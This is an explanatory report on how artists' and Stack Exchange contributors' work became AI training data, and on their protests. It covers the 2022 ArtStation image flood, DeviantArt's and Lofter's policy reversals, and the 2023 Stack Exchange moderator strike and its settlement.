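# Protests by artists and online knowledge communities against AI training on their work

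## How art and answers became training data

From late 2022, illustrators, writers and volunteers on question-and-answer websites protested against the use of their work to train generative AI, software that produces pictures or text on request. Researchers and companies had copied the work from the open web, mostly without asking, naming or paying the people who made it. Some protesters flooded art sites with identical images or stopped moderating their forums. Others deleted their old posts, altered their files so that a model would misread them, moved to new platforms, lobbied for new laws or sued.

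Training data is the material an AI model learns from. It has come to include ordinary posts, such as a painting of a dragon that an illustrator might put on a public portfolio site, or an answer that a programmer might write on Stack Overflow, the largest site in the Stack Exchange network of question-and-answer sites.

### The painting

The portfolio site shows the dragon on a web page. In the page's code, an image tag gives the address of the picture file and often a short description, called alt-text, which screen readers read aloud to blind visitors. Eventually a crawler, a program that visits web pages and downloads them, reaches the page. Copying material from websites automatically and in bulk is called scraping.

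The most important crawler here is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that the entrepreneur Gil Elbaz founded in 2007. It has collected web pages since 2008 and gives them away, usually in monthly batches. The October 2026 release holds 2.16 billion pages. Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), so it misses a lot of social media, but it does collect pages like public portfolios.

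LAION, a German nonprofit, turned this archive into a catalogue of captioned pictures. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the group searched Common Crawl's records for image tags with alt-text, downloaded the pictures, and ran each picture and its text through CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits an image. LAION dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored below 0.26. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion.

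LAION published links to pictures rather than the pictures themselves. Each row in LAION-5B holds a picture's web address, caption, height and width, CLIP score, and automatic estimates of whether it has a watermark or sexual content. Anyone who wants to train on a picture has to download it from that address. If an illustrator takes a painting down, the link stops working for later downloaders, but nothing changes for anyone who already has the file.

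The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion used the English part of LAION-5B, together with a high-resolution subset and a subset that an automatic scorer had rated as attractive. Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended, but did not require, that people use the collection for academic research only. Their paper also presents Stable Diffusion as evidence of the collection's usefulness and thanks Stability AI, the company behind the generator, for financial support. LAION later issued a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, which *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes as having about 5.5 billion pairs. The revision removed 2,236 links to suspected child sexual abuse material but did not address artists' complaints about copyright.

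Then comes the training itself. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, and Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, call such models "nothing more than image denoisers". The training program takes a clean picture $x$, picks a random step $t$ and some random noise $\varepsilon$, and mixes them:

$$x' = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The factor $a_t$ falls from 1, which leaves the picture clean, to 0, which leaves only noise. The model $f_\theta$ receives the noisy picture $x'$ and predicts the noise $\varepsilon$. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, $\theta$, to reduce the error $\|\varepsilon - f_\theta(x',t)\|^2$. In a generator that works from text, the model also receives the caption, so it learns to link the word "dragon" to what dragons look like. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes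 a little at a time, guided by the user's words.

### The answer

The programmer's answer can enter training data in two ways. Common Crawl can pick up the page, as with the painting. Stack Exchange has also for years released a data dump, a periodic download of all public posts on the network, which requires no scraping. *Skill over Scale* (2023) lists the dump's contents as user profiles, questions, answers, comments, tags and votes, sorted into files that a database can load.

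AI researchers liked Stack Exchange's data because it was large, clean and already organized as questions and answers. For *The Pile*, an 825 GiB collection of English text, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) included 32.20 GiB of it, hoping to make models better at answering questions on many subjects. Two years later, Meta used a dump of the data to train its language model LLaMA. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) say in *LLaMA* that they kept the 28 largest sites, removed the formatting code and sorted the answers by score, highest first. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) describes a similar layout, in which each document is a question followed by the answer the asker accepted and then the other answers in order of votes.

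The developers took both the programmer's text and the ranking of answers. The ranking was also the work of volunteers, who had spent years voting good answers up and bad ones down. For the code model in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), the developers took 11 million questions from the September 2023 dump, dropped any with fewer than three answers, and then filtered out answers that did not match their questions. The LLaMA recipe mentions no step for keeping the answerer's name with the answer.

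Stack Exchange made up 2% of LLaMA's training mix, Common Crawl 67%, and C4, another filtered copy of Common Crawl, 15%. The same Stack Exchange answer may well have been included more than once. A language model learns from such text by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers after each batch of predictions. LLaMA's training data came to about 1.4 trillion tokens, and training used most of them once.

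This reliance on a free archive was normal. The Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), as cited by Common Crawl, found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data. Some AI companies also run their own crawlers. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes crawlers that gather training data, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, from those that fetch a page to answer a chatbot user's question and those that index pages for AI search. The companies say they do not train directly on what the search crawlers retrieve, but site owners cannot check this. A site owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask any of these crawlers to stay away, but the crawlers can ignore the request.

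### What stays in the model

Training produces a file of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. According to Nasr and colleagues, Stable Diffusion had 890 million parameters and trained on 160 million pictures. That is about five and a half numbers per picture, far too few to hold a copy of each. The dragon painting contributed many tiny adjustments to these numbers, mixed in with those from every other picture, so the file has no entry for it that somebody could look up and erase.

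*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that a developer can delete a picture from a training collection, because a collection works like a database. To remove the picture's influence from a model, the developer typically has to train a new model without it, which is often prohibitively expensive for a large model. Even retraining may not give the artist the result they want. For example, a developer could remove every copyrighted image of Spiderman, and the new model might still draw something that resembles him because it generalises from the rest of its training data.

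Deleting a page keeps the work out of later crawls but does not change existing models or remove archived copies. Common Crawl describes its raw archive files as immutable once written, and removal from them is slow. PPC Land's *common crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* quotes emails made public by Thomas Heldrup of the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents rights holders. In July 2024 the alliance had asked Common Crawl to remove its members' content, and in December Common Crawl's lawyer replied that "approximately 50%" was gone. On Stack Exchange, volunteers shared copies of the data dump over peer-to-peer networks because they feared that the company would stop providing it. This protected the posts from the company, but it also meant that authors who later wanted to withdraw their posts could not delete them from those copies.

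Models generally hold no copies of their training data, but there are exceptions. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization, in which a piece of training data is stored in some form in the model's weights, from extraction, in which the model reproduces it. People often confuse the two. For text, researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, roughly 37 words, before they rule out coincidence.

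Nasr and colleagues searched for such copies in Stable Diffusion's output. They generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most-duplicated training pictures and found 109 near-copies among the 175 million results. Most were of pictures that occurred at least 100 times in the training data. The same search on the 10,000 most unusual pictures found none. An illustrator whose picture appeared online only once has little reason to expect a replica from that model, although the same team extracted three one-off pictures from Imagen, a larger Google model. Memorization of books is also uneven. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports tests of 14 models on 200 books. Most models had not memorized most of the books, but the researchers could extract a near-perfect copy of a Harry Potter novel from one model by giving it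 the first few words.

### Who holds which rights

The illustrator owns the copyright in the dragon from the moment of painting it, without having to register it, unless a contract gives it to an employer or client. Copyright gives the owner control over copying, adapting and distributing the work. Several people can hold it at once. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music track with several singers, a songwriter, a producer and a sampled artist. Copyright does not usually cover style, so somebody who paints a new dragon in the illustrator's style has generally not infringed it. The law therefore gives artists little help against the kind of imitation that many of them mind most.

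When an illustrator posts a picture, a typical platform's terms of service let the illustrator keep the copyright but give the platform a licence to store, copy and display the work. The platform needs that permission to function, but the wording is often broad and may let it pass its rights on to other companies, which becomes important once AI developers offer to pay for access. A third party that scrapes the picture from the site has no such licence. The main question in the lawsuits is whether training requires one, and American developers plead fair use, an exception to copyright.

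A programmer who posts an answer on Stack Exchange, by contrast, still owns it but has already given everyone permission to reuse it. The site publishes users' posts under versions of CC BY-SA, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse a work, even commercially, if they credit the author and share adaptations under the same terms. The programmer cannot revoke that permission for people who follow these terms. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a text collection limited to public-domain and openly licensed material, could therefore include Stack Exchange posts. People disagree about whether the licence permits training a model that does not credit the authors.

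The two complaints therefore start from different places. The illustrator never gave strangers permission. The programmer did, and asks what became of the conditions.

### Two grievances and three demands

Protesters often objected both to developers using people's work as training data and to AI-generated material competing with human work or making it harder to find.

*AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) found complaints on Stack Exchange about both the uncredited use of members' work and the chatbot answers posted to the site. The study drew on interviews with 14 current and former users, moderators and employees, and on 2,070 messages about the site's 2023 strike. A former moderator complained that after 15 years of providing data "now we are not even mentioned". Others were angry about newcomers who pasted in chatbot answers to collect reputation points and left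 unpaid moderators to deal with the bad ones. Liu and colleagues cite earlier accounts of a similar pair of complaints among artists, about plagiarism and lost jobs.

The objections to how AI models are trained and to what they produce are related, because a chatbot that has learned from Stack Overflow can spare people a visit to the site. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) used Stack Overflow's own data dump to look for signs of this. But a remedy for one objection may do nothing for the other. An image generator trained entirely on pictures its developer had paid for would still compete with illustrators for commissions. If a forum banned all AI-written answers, its old answers would remain in the models.

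Protesters asked for consent, credit and compensation. Consent means that a developer needs the maker's permission before training. Credit means naming the people whose work was used, which is hard because nobody has a reliable way to trace a given output back to particular training examples. Compensation means payment, but the price is hard to set. Hutiri and colleagues observe that a work's value to people has no direct relation to its value as one of billions of samples used to train a model. They treat consent as the precondition for payment, because someone who cannot refuse cannot bargain. Not every protester wanted all three. Several Stack Exchange contributors did not object to the company earning money from commercial users, as long as the data stayed open to researchers and the public.

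Consent can be opt-in, where a developer may use a work for training only if its maker has agreed first, or opt-out, where the developer may use it unless the maker objects. The two differ in how they treat people who do nothing, which on the web is nearly everyone, including people who have died, lost their passwords or never heard of LAION. Hutiri and colleagues, who work at Sony AI, part of a group with large music and film holdings, argue that opt-out amounts to "opt-in by default". Their practical objections carry weight regardless of their employer's interests. An artist cannot find every copy of a picture on other people's websites or notify every AI developer, and an objection that arrives after training is too late for that model.

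Nobody can write to the owners of 5.85 billion pictures, so developers can argue that a strict opt-in rule would end collections on that scale or leave them to companies that already hold rights to large archives. Hutiri and colleagues concede that artists' resistance to scraping reduces the variety and quality of the data available for training. They also consider a simple yes or no to training too crude, because it covers every later use of the model. They propose that software check the conditions set by a work's creator each time a user asks for an output.

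### The main episodes

- **November 2022:** DeviantArt, an art-sharing site, launches an image generator and, after an outcry from users, marks all their work as off limits for AI training by default.
- **December 2022:** Artists fill the portfolio site ArtStation with "No to AI" images.
- **January 2023:** Three artists sue Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in California.
- **March 2023:** University of Chicago researchers release Glaze, a program that alters pictures to hinder the copying of an artist's style.
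- **May to September 2023:** Hollywood screenwriters strike and win contract terms on AI.
- **June to August 2023:** Moderators and contributors at Stack Exchange strike over the company's policy on AI-generated posts.
- **January 2024:** The Glaze team releases Nightshade, which is meant to damage models that train on altered pictures.
- **May 2024:** Stack Overflow announces a deal with OpenAI, and some users delete or deface their answers.
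- **June 2024:** Artists leave Instagram for Cara, a portfolio site that bans AI images, over Meta's plans to train on public posts.
- **October 2024:** Thousands of writers, musicians and actors sign a statement against unlicensed training.
- **June 2025:** The UK Parliament passes a data act without the disclosure duties that artists had sought, and gives ministers nine months to report on AI and copyright.
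- **September 2025:** Anthropic agrees to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors over pirated books.
- **November 2025:** The High Court in London rejects most of Getty Images' case against Stability AI.
- **September 2026:** With copyright suits still running, Cooper warns plaintiffs against relying on a disputed study of how much of a book a model can reproduce.

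## Flooding art sites with protest images

ArtStation is a portfolio site for game, film and television artists, and art directors use it to find people to hire. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, bought it in 2021, and by late 2022 it had more than 3 million users by its own count. According to The Decoder's *Artists fight "Trending on Artstation" by trending on Artstation* (2022), "trending on ArtStation" was the phrase people most often added when asking an image generator for high-quality digital art, because it steered the generator toward the popular ArtStation pictures in its training data.

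In early December 2022, AI-generated pictures began appearing on ArtStation's front page. Many artists considered them theft and also worried about getting hired. 80 Level's *ArtStation's Artists Have United in Protest Against AI-Generated Images* quotes Jon Neimeister, an art lead on the game *Smite*, who warned that if AI art flooded the site, art directors and artists would both leave. Neimeister wanted at least tags and filters, while Jessie Lam, a storyboard artist, wanted the site to ban AI images entirely.

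### Three weeks on ArtStation

The illustrator Alexander Nanitchkov made the protest picture, a red prohibition sign over the letters "AI" with a caption rejecting AI-generated images, and shared it on Twitter on December 5. The costume designer Imogen Chayes later posted it on ArtStation, where another illustrator, Nicholas Kole, saw it slipping down the page while an AI picture was doing well. Kole said in Vice's *Artists Are Revolting Against AI Art on ArtStation* (2022) that the plan was simply to post the same picture "and see if I could keep it trending". Kole did so on December 13 and invited others on Twitter to join in.

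Copies of the picture made up most of the trending page by the end of that day, according to Know Your Meme's *ArtStation Anti-AI Protest*. Nobody seems to have counted the copies, but early reports put the number of artists taking part in the hundreds, and later ones in the thousands. Kotaku's *ArtStation Responds To AI Controversy, Makes Things Worse* reported that moderators removed many of the first copies, but users kept posting more.

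ArtStation answered on December 14 with a page of frequently asked questions. It would not ban AI art, because its rules did not forbid artists to use AI in their work. It planned to let artists tag their work as off limits for AI training, but would not apply the tags by default. It said it did not want its rules to hold back AI research and business that respected artists' choices and copyright law. It also denied having any deals with AI developers. Users reacted badly. The top reply to the announcement, expressing a wish to see critics outvote ArtStation, had 14,600 likes when PC Gamer published *World's biggest art portfolio site embroiled in user protest against AI art*. Some users deleted their accounts, and others reposted the sign with the words "Round Two, You're Not Listening".

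Two days later ArtStation introduced the NoAI tag, a label in a page's code asking AI developers not to use the work, and changed its terms of service to forbid training on tagged work. Many artists were still unhappy. Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators* reported complaints that the tag was off by default and that users had to add it to their works one by one. The first complaint, which Nanitchkov shared, was correct. The second seems to have been mistaken, or at least out of date within a day, because ArtStation's *NoAI Tagging on Projects* (2022) describes an account setting that tags all of a user's current and future projects at once.

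Tim Sweeney, Epic's chief executive, defended the default over the holidays in posts quoted in *ArtStation is hiding anti-AI artwork images on its platform* (Carter, 2022). He argued that blocking AI by default would prohibit uses that copyright law might permit as fair use, and that the choice belonged to individual artists rather than to Epic. But artists would have had the same choice under either default, because they could have switched the tag off as easily as on. The default matters only for artists who don't change the setting, and for them Epic preferred to leave the question to copyright law, which ArtStation had just called "new and unsettled".

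By then, after several days of pasting Nanitchkov's sign, artists had begun to draw their own protest pictures, including one by Jeremy Vitry that made fun of the generators' trouble with drawing hands. On December 22 ArtStation confirmed that it was "moderating" posts that broke its terms of service, and users found that their protest posts had disappeared from view. The company did not name the rule, but Carter's best guess was the one against "spam and other bulk messages".

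### Could the signs spoil a model?

Some supporters believed that the protest images would also damage image generators' output. Futurism's *No artist gave consent to have their art used* (2022) called this disinformation because models such as Stable Diffusion had already finished training on older collections, so new uploads could not affect them. Developers had already downloaded the pictures listed in LAION-5B, the catalogue of captioned pictures used to train Stable Diffusion.

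That leaves models that developers might train later, on a newer crawl. Suppose that artists posted 10,000 signs, which is generous given the reports, and that a crawler found all of them and every one passed LAION's filters. In a collection the size of LAION-5B, their share would be

$$\frac{10{,}000}{5{,}850{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000017 = 0.00017\%$$

or about one picture in 585,000. To reach 1%, the protesters would have needed roughly 59 million signs, about 20 from every ArtStation user. Stable Diffusion's developers trained on a smaller selection, which *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* puts at 160 million pictures. Even there, 10,000 signs would have been one picture in 16,000.

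Captions matter as well as the percentage, because a generator learns from pictures and captions together. What a model draws for the word "dragon" depends on the pictures captioned "dragon", and the protest signs had different captions. Ten thousand copies of a "No to AI" sign would mostly teach a model to draw that sign. To change what a model draws for the phrase "trending on ArtStation", the protesters would have had to write that phrase into the signs' captions, because a picture's position on the trending page does not by itself enter the training data. A small number of pictures might do more harm if somebody designed them to distort what a model learns about one particular word, as the makers of Nightshade later attempted.

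Developers can easily find and remove thousands of copies of one picture. If they left the copies of Nanitchkov's sign in, the model would most likely memorize it. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* showed that Stable Diffusion had memorized some heavily duplicated pictures. The model might then reproduce the sign nearly perfectly on request, with no change to the other images it generates.

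### What a full front page could do

The flood makes more sense as a way to put pressure on ArtStation. A trending page shows only so many pictures at once, so a few thousand of the site's 3 million users can fill it. The page was also how the company presented itself to customers, and anyone who opened it that week to look for a concept artist saw row after row of complaints about the site.

The protest was also easy to join. Uploading a ready-made picture took a minute, and each copy appeared in an artist's own portfolio, where colleagues could see who had taken part. This helps explain how two people's posts became a mass protest in a day. "After that it was all organic," Kole told Vice. Reporters covered the flood from the first day, and Epic had to explain itself to them. Epic announced its plan for tags one day after Kole's post and introduced the tag three days after the post. The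 company said it was already working on giving users more control, so the protest may only have sped up that work, but the timing was probably not a coincidence.

Futurism also credited the protests with persuading Stability AI to let artists opt out of training for future versions of Stable Diffusion. That claim is less certain, because artists had been criticizing Stability AI in many places for months, and Futurism gave no evidence that the ArtStation flood in particular led to the decision.

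The weakness of flooding is that the site's owner controls the page, so ArtStation could tolerate the signs for a week and then remove them. The protesters' sign objected to AI-generated images, and Kole described a policy against such images on the site as "the main thing we are asking for". ArtStation instead offered a tag against training, which was a small gain for artists who objected to scraping but did nothing yet about competition from AI pictures.

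In early 2023 ArtStation added a way to hide AI work from its galleries, search results and marketplace. According to ArtStation's *AI Filters* (2023), the filter for marketplace products relied on a "CreatedWithAI" label that sellers applied to their own products. A seller could pass off a generated picture as handmade by leaving off the label.

### DeviantArt gave way faster

A month before the ArtStation flood, users of DeviantArt, an older and larger art-sharing site, had got it to label their work as off-limits to AI training by default, which ArtStation refused to do. On November 11, 2022, DeviantArt launched DreamUp, an image generator built on Stable Diffusion. It also gave users a label to keep their work out of AI datasets, but left it off by default. Users had to apply the label to one work at a time, and many of the site's more than 60 million members had uploaded thousands of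 works. The company said that quicker options were too complicated to build. According to Artnet News' *DeviantArt's New A.I. Generator Angers Artists*, DeviantArt reversed its decision in less than 12 hours and labelled everything on the site as not authorized for AI training.

So angry comments and posts could make a company reverse a decision without anyone having to fill its front page. DeviantArt was in a more awkward position than ArtStation because it was selling a generator to the people whose work it hosted. It also gave up little in its reversal. DreamUp kept running on Stable Diffusion, whose developers had trained it on pictures from across the web, including DeviantArt. In DeviantArt's *Create AI-Generated Art Fairly with DreamUp*, the company says that it never used members' work to train DreamUp and that it had not agreed to the earlier scraping. Even if both statements are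 true, members' pictures could have helped to train the model that DeviantArt was now charging them to use.

Some artists therefore called the new default "meaningless". One of them said in Dazed's *I feel betrayed* that it was "basically just a tag", which recorded an artist's refusal but didn't enforce it. DeviantArt also let artists who worried about imitation apply to have their names blocked from DreamUp prompts. Staff reviewed the applications by hand and approved only artists who met the company's criteria.

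### The same sign in China

In March 2023 Lofter, a Chinese blogging platform popular with illustrators and fan-fiction writers, introduced an AI generator for profile pictures. NetEase, an internet and games company, owns Lofter. Lofter's users copied the ArtStation protesters' method and slogan. The "No To A.I. Generated Images" poster soon dominated Lofter's section for AI drawings, as RADII's *Creatives in China Are Pissed About Lofter's A.I. Art Generator* reported, and many users said they would leave.

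Lofter's defence was much like DeviantArt's. According to Pandaily's *NetEase-backed LOFTER's Avatar Generation Function Triggers Infringement Dispute*, the company said that the tool's training data came from open sources rather than from users' original works, that the test was not for profit, and that it would compensate authors for any infringement. This gave artists little reassurance, because "open sources" could include work they had posted elsewhere on the open web.

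In *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, Runshan Fu, Anindya Ghose and Hongxian Huang of New York University compared two policy changes on Chinese art platforms. Creators became less active on Lofter after it launched its AI generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI-generated art. The drop on Lofter was larger among popular creators and those who also posted on other sites, the people whose departure would hurt a platform most. The researchers argue that creators were reacting more to what they inferred from each policy about the platform's commitment to human artists than to the generator's features or how strictly the ban was enforced.

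The study does not isolate the effect of the flood of protest images, since Lofter's users were responding to the launch and to one another's protests at the same time. It does suggest that a platform owner should take a front page full of protest images seriously, because a measurable number of the artists who said they would stop contributing did stop.

Later that year, Chinese artists boycotted a different platform, Xiaohongshu. Wang and Yeung reported for CNN, in *Chinese artists boycott big social media platform over AI-generated images*, that in August an illustrator who uses the name Snow Fish accused the company of training its image generator, Trik AI, on her work without permission. Trik AI specialized in traditional Chinese painting, so it competed unusually directly with artists who worked in that style. In November four artists sued the company.

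### What lasted

In 2026, DeviantArt still told members in *UPDATE All Deviations Are Opted Out of AI Datasets* that nobody may train AI on their work unless they opt in.

ArtStation's users waited almost four years for the site to turn on its NoAI tag by default. Epic kept the default off until it sold the site in August 2026 to KitBash, a company that runs platforms for 3D art. Within about a month, KitBash had turned the tag on for all new uploads and applied it to existing work. 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work* reports that KitBash also began working with Cloudflare, a company that filters website traffic, to block known AI crawlers, but conceded that no measure could fully protect pictures that anyone can view.

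KitBash, ArtStation's new owner, announced that "Artists should not have to opt in to ask us to safeguard their work." A protester had made a similar demand in December 2022, tweeting that "Artists should not have to opt out in order to protect our work". The protesters had made the demand so familiar that a new owner seeking goodwill knew what to offer. The change came only with a new owner, because Sweeney had rejected it on principle and the protest images had not changed his mind. Plunkett (2026), in *ArtStation Has New Owners*, found that professional artists' reactions fell mostly between "finally" and "fine, but it's too late", and thought this was fair, because AI companies would have been scraping the site for years.

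ArtStation still allows AI art, despite the demand on the protest sign. KitBash admitted in September that the old label and filters had not stopped generated pictures from crowding the site, and in November it introduced stricter ones. Uploaders must now declare whether they used generative AI for all, part or none of a work, and the site hides declared AI work from visitors unless they change their settings. Users can also report pictures they suspect of being AI-generated. On the "Strict" setting, a few reports are enough to hide a picture, so a handful of mistaken or spiteful users could hide a human artist's painting. Creative Bloq's *Is ArtStation's new AI art policy good enough?* describes a mixed response from artists.

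## The 2023 moderators' strike at Stack Exchange

Stack Exchange's volunteers did much of the daily work of keeping its sites usable, and in June 2023 many of them stopped. This work gave them more leverage than protesters had on ArtStation, which could hide protest pictures whenever it liked and keep running.

The strikers were protesting mainly against chatbot-written answers on the sites and the company's decision to change the rules on such answers without consulting them. Soon after the strike began, they also demanded access to the network's data. Many contributors also resented AI developers' use of their answers without credit, but the strike letter contained no demands about AI training.

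### What the volunteers did

Stack Exchange gives users moderating powers gradually. Users earn reputation points when others vote for their posts. With enough points, users can flag and edit other people's posts, and later vote to close or delete them. According to Stack Overflow's *Our Theory of Moderation, Re-visited* (2018), people who talk about the site's "mods" often mean these experienced users.

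Above them are the "diamond" moderators, whom users elect or staff appoint. There were 538 across the network in June 2023. They can act alone, and they deal with cases that voting cannot settle. Volunteers also write some of the tools. One group, Charcoal, runs SmokeDetector, a program that finds spam and flags it for deletion.

The company's community managers mostly support the volunteer moderators rather than moderate. *Why I'm signing the Stack Overflow strike letter*, a blog post by a former employee, contrasts this with social media companies that pay moderators, often through contractors in the Philippines or India. Stack Exchange saves that money and gets moderators who know their subjects. On a mathematics site, for example, moderators need some mathematics to recognize a bad answer. But volunteers can leave at any time, so the company has to keep their trust.

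The researcher Damien Renard described moderators as having authority over users while remaining subordinate to the platform's rules, in a talk summarized by Bruns (2024) in *A Moderator Strike on StackExchange over the Acceptance of AI-Generated Content*. A written moderator agreement sets out what moderators and the company owe each other.

### One policy in two versions

Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT answers in December 2022. Anyone could produce one in seconds, and it usually read well enough for voters to miss its mistakes. The company at first accepted the ban and let each site on the network choose its own rule. A help page, which the former employee's post reproduces, allowed moderators to suspend people without warning for up to 30 days if they pasted in GPT text. The company also increased the wait between new users' first posts from three minutes to 30.

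On May 29, 2023, Stack Exchange privately sent its diamond moderators new instructions. Except in very narrow circumstances, they could no longer delete posts or suspend users over AI use, and they had to ignore or decline flags reporting it. In a milder public announcement on May 30, the company asked for "a very strict standard of evidence" before a suspension and ruled out guesses based on writing style or behaviour. Moderators had to follow the stricter private version, but confidentiality rules prevented them from telling users what was in it.

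The announcement also suggested that moderators might have been biased for or against people from particular countries, though it said this was not the moderators' fault. The former employee thought the company should have raised any evidence of bias with them privately.

### Stopping work

Mithical, a moderator on the sites for literature, AI and constructed languages, helped write the open letter that began the strike on June 5. In *Special thanks to Mithical for their role in helping to resolve the recent strike*, Mithical recalls that the organizers reused software from a 2019 protest letter. The letter that began the strike accused the company of "a near-total prohibition on moderating AI-generated content" and described the strike as a last resort. The strikers wanted the company to withdraw the policy, publish the private instructions and consult them before future changes.

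*General moderation strike* (2023), a notice on the Mathematics site, said the strike was narrowly about AI-written posts and more broadly about the company's failure to work with moderators. DevClass identified the same two issues. The data demand came later, after the company halted the data dump. The company restored the dump before the end of June, but the main dispute continued.

Diamond moderators stopped handling flags, and other users stopped flagging and reviewing posts. Charcoal switched off SmokeDetector. *June 5 strike* (2023), a notice on the Astronomy site, told supporters not to vote for spam or do any other damage, because this was to be a "strike of inaction". The strikers disagreed about whether to stop posting questions and answers too.

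Spam was the most visible result. On Server Fault, a site for system administrators, SmokeDetector had helped to remove most posts by a persistent group of pirate-video spammers within five minutes. During the strike, spam often stayed up for half an hour or more, Mithical said in IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow*. Wu and colleagues report that posts awaiting review also piled up, especially on Stack Overflow. But in early July one user wrote that they saw no sign of the strike outside the discussion pages, and wondered whether the sites needed volunteer moderators at all. Nobody seems to have measured how much the sites deteriorated, so it is unclear how typical that experience was.

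### How many took part

The published counts differ mostly because they come from different days. On June 5 the company said that 11% of moderators had stopped work, according to Gizmodo's *Stack Overflow Moderators Stop Work in Protest of Lax AI-Generated Content Guidelines*. That would be about 59 people. Going by the dates beside the names on the letter, 91 current moderators had signed by the end of that day, 113 by June 10 and 125 by June 27.

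The company soon revised its figure to 22%, which is close to 113 out of 538. Mithical gave IT Brew a count of 127 around June 9. That count probably included some former moderators and staff, since only about 110 current moderators had signed by then. The larger totals, well over 1,100 signatures by June 9 and 1,500 by June 27, include everyone who signed, mostly ordinary users.

The share of all moderators who joined also understates the strike's impact. On Stack Overflow, by far the busiest site, 15 of the 24 moderators were taking part, according to Tech Newsday's *Stack Overflow moderators strike over limited authority to remove AI-generated content* (2023). A moderator told Wu and colleagues that a small site could manage for several days without its moderators, but Stack Overflow's queues would fill up immediately.

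### The company's case

The company believed that moderators were suspending innocent people. Its vice president of community, Philippe Beaudette, set out the evidence at length in *GPT on the platform*, a post on the network's policy forum, and some of that evidence was strong.

Stack Exchange staff had run an AI detector from Hugging Face on 500 answers posted before GPT's release, so anything it flagged was a false positive. The detector gives each text a score from 0 to 1. With the cut-off at 0.5, it wrongly flagged about one answer in 5.5, and at 0.9 about one in 13. Stack Exchange would not discuss using such a tool unless it wrongly flagged fewer than one in 50. The detector met that standard only at a cut-off of 0.9975, where it might also have missed much AI-generated text.

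The strikers mostly agreed that AI detectors worked poorly, but said they had never relied on them much and had used other signs to recognize AI answers. So the test showed that the detectors were unreliable, but not how often the moderators were wrong.

Beaudette's other argument was about the moderators. Stack Exchange saves a draft whenever a user stops typing for a few seconds, so someone who pastes in a finished answer leaves fewer drafts than someone who types one. From the ratio of answers with few drafts to answers with many, staff estimated that AI answers on Stack Overflow had dropped from about 700 a week in early 2023 to between 70 and 100. Yet suspensions had stayed high. Of the users who posted at least three answers in a given week, 6.6% were suspended within three weeks, compared with 0.4% before the ban. If each suspended user had posted three AI answers, Beaudette reasoned,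 there should have been at least 330 such answers a week. The much lower estimate suggested that many of the suspended users had written their own answers.

This argument depends heavily on the figure of three answers per person. At that rate, 330 answers come from about 110 people. If moderators had suspended those people for one AI answer each, the expected total would be about 110 answers a week, barely above the company's estimate. The draft count could also miss people who pasted in an answer and then edited it. Beaudette accepted that measurement error or a change in users' habits might explain the gap, but thought the evidence for either was weak.

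The company had a stronger argument about appeals. Staff could nearly always confirm a moderator's reasons when users contested other kinds of suspension, but they often could not do so for suspensions over suspected AI use, and they had no reliable test for it. Even if moderators were usually right, a person they had wrongly suspended had little chance of proving the mistake.

The company also had a commercial worry, because the number of people posting three or more answers a week had fallen by 42% since ChatGPT's release. Those people used to write about half of all the answers. Beaudette argued that no community could withstand suspending about 7% of its most active contributors each week, even if every suspension was correct. The strikers could reply that a site full of plausible wrong answers would lose people too. But the company did not give moderators its figures until June 6, the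 day after the strike began.

### The August agreement

The company asked the strikers to choose three negotiators. They elected Cody Gray, Makyen and Mithical, who met Beaudette and two other employees on a private server on Discord, a chat service that the company did not control. After several weeks they announced an agreement on August 2. Its main terms were:

- Moderators could again delete AI-written answers, on the basis of one strong sign or several weaker ones. They would normally warn a user before suspending them. The list of signs would stay private, so that posters could not learn to avoid them, and staff had to approve additions.
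- The company published its private instructions from May, which no longer applied.
- Moderators would have at least seven business days to comment on any binding policy for the whole network. Staff could not order them to act against ordinary users without a public policy.
- The company committed itself to providing the data dump for free, along with its online search tool for the data and its API, an interface through which other programs can fetch posts.
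- If moderators voted that the company had broken the moderator agreement, it would have to reverse its action and apologize in public.

The deal also fixed a misunderstanding that had made the dispute worse. Moderators had been telling suspended users to contact staff if they disagreed with the decision, assuming staff would then ask the moderator for an explanation. But the company's internal guidance was that staff should almost never ask. The company changed this guidance and promised to warn people who pasted text into the answer box, because many suspended users had not known about the ban.

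The moderators' new power to find the company in breach was limited. The provisional rules required 20% of moderators to vote and 90% of those voting to agree. With 541 moderators by then, that meant about 108 votes, at least 97 of them against the company. Nearly everyone who had signed the strike letter as a moderator would have had to vote. No outside body would enforce the result, and the strikers believed the company had already broken the existing agreement once.

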